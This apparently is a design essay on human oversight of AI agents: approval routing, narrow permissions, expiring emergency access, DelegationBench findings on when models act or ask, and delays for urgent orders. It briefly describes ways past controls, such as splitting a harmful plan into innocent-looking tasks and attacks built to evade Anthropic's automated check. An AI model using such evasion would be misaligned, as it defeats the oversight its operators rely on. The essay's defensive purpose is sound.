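*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort actions. Software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then approves anything on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, wrote a prototype that sent each of Claude Code's pending actions to a small model (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Zhou shelved the prototype when Anthropic released its own automated check. He now uses that check for all his coding, but still reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

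Vorwerck's article, written for Anthropic, gives no figures on what the prototype caught or missed. Even a tenth of the actions may be too many for a person to review well. If a team's agents took 500 actions a day, the reviewer would get 50 requests. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after seeing that many requests in a session.

Sending people only unusual actions for approval should leave them fewer to review. IMDA's examples include an agent opening a database unrelated to its job and an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A payment of $1 million to an account the company has never paid before would also count as unusual, even if the finance director ordered it.

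People can also make some decisions in advance, when they have time to think. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, lets an agent run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director decides which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits.

Approvals should be narrow. In Claude Code, an automated check blocks force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. Telling Claude that it "can force-push" doesn't lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. AWS also recommends recording who made each decision and monitoring how many requests are waiting. A long queue delays good actions without making anyone review them more carefully.

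### Build an emergency path that expires

For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent access only when needed and only for as long as the task takes. An emergency path could work the same way. During an outage, an engineer might get an hour of extra permissions for a short list of actions, such as pausing programs and restoring backups. A second person would have to approve any extension, and within days someone outside the team would review what happened.

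The list should leave out anything that moves money, because allowing such actions was the weakness of Beanstalk's emergency route. There seems to be no published test of such a path for AI agents, so the case for it depends on precedents from finance and government.

### Can the AI sort instructions correctly?

Targeting fails if the agent doesn't recognize which instructions are dangerous. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. It included 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. About half of the pairs also differed in other ways, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the models clearly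 differ in how strongly they respond to the same dangers.

Models were also less cautious when they carried out tasks themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and all ten models stopped to ask less often than when they had judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of cases when judging actions, but asked the user anything in 4.2% when carrying out tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why.

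The best approach is to give the agent explicit rules. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, they were 97% to 100% accurate, and all six mistakes were unnecessary questions. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers limits built into the tools. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, even if it misunderstands an instruction.

This largely answers the objection for features people can write down in advance, such as the size of a payment. It doesn't help much when people disagree about the right answer. Pochampally's three human labelers agreed only moderately about when an agent should act. In eight of 12 scenarios where the user hadn't asked for the action, most labelers would still have let the agent go ahead.

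People can also deliberately evade the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone can split a harmful plan into tasks that each look innocent. Adding up related actions, as banks do with cash deposits, would catch some of these plans. After Anthropic strengthened its automated check, the check still missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had designed to get past it.

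### What if everything is urgent?

If urgent instructions skip the delay, principals will learn to call everything urgent. An agent can resist this by checking the claim itself, for example by using monitoring software to see whether a server is down. OpenAI likewise warns that instructions on a web page are not permission, however urgent they look.

Urgency should also matter less for some actions than for others. In the example, the one-hour check on deleting records would be worthwhile unless waiting cost more than about $100,000 an hour. A manager who wants to skip the check should have to explain where that loss would come from. Reviewing emergency requests afterward would expose someone who declares an emergency every week. These safeguards should work well inside a company, but they fail if whoever instructs the AI controls both the evidence and the reviewers, as a government might.

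### Does a delay without a reviewer teach anyone anything?

A delay usually doesn't help unless someone learns something during it, and a designer who can't say who that will be should remove the delay. The exception is when the person who gave the instruction may reconsider, as some handgun buyers seem to during waiting periods. Even then, new information helps more than time alone. If a finance director tells an AI to make a payment, a message that the company has never paid this account before would be much more useful than an hour's delay.

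Companies can check whether their reviewers are paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret because it could mean careless reviewers or a well-behaved agent. Sending reviewers fake dangerous requests would distinguish the two.

### Orders given in a real emergency

The hardest objection is that the most dangerous orders may come during real emergencies. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, most of them American citizens. Soldiers and officials took months to carry out the policy, and the Supreme Court upheld the removals in 1944. Neither the months it took nor the Court's review stopped the policy, so delaying an AI agent by an hour would be a weak defense against a similar order.

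The best approach is to decide in advance which actions an agent may take without the usual delay in an emergency. These can include pausing a system, restoring a backup or warning people about a fire, but should never include using force against people. For example, the agent could send an evacuation warning, which residents can ignore, but it couldn't force them out of their homes.

This rule would occasionally delay a justified arrest, but the harm should be small as long as human police can act instead. In the United States, officers can arrest a dangerous person without a warrant, and a judge must generally review the arrest within 48 hours. If a government replaced most of its police with machines, the rule could leave it unable to respond to a real attack, which would give it a strong reason to remove the rule.
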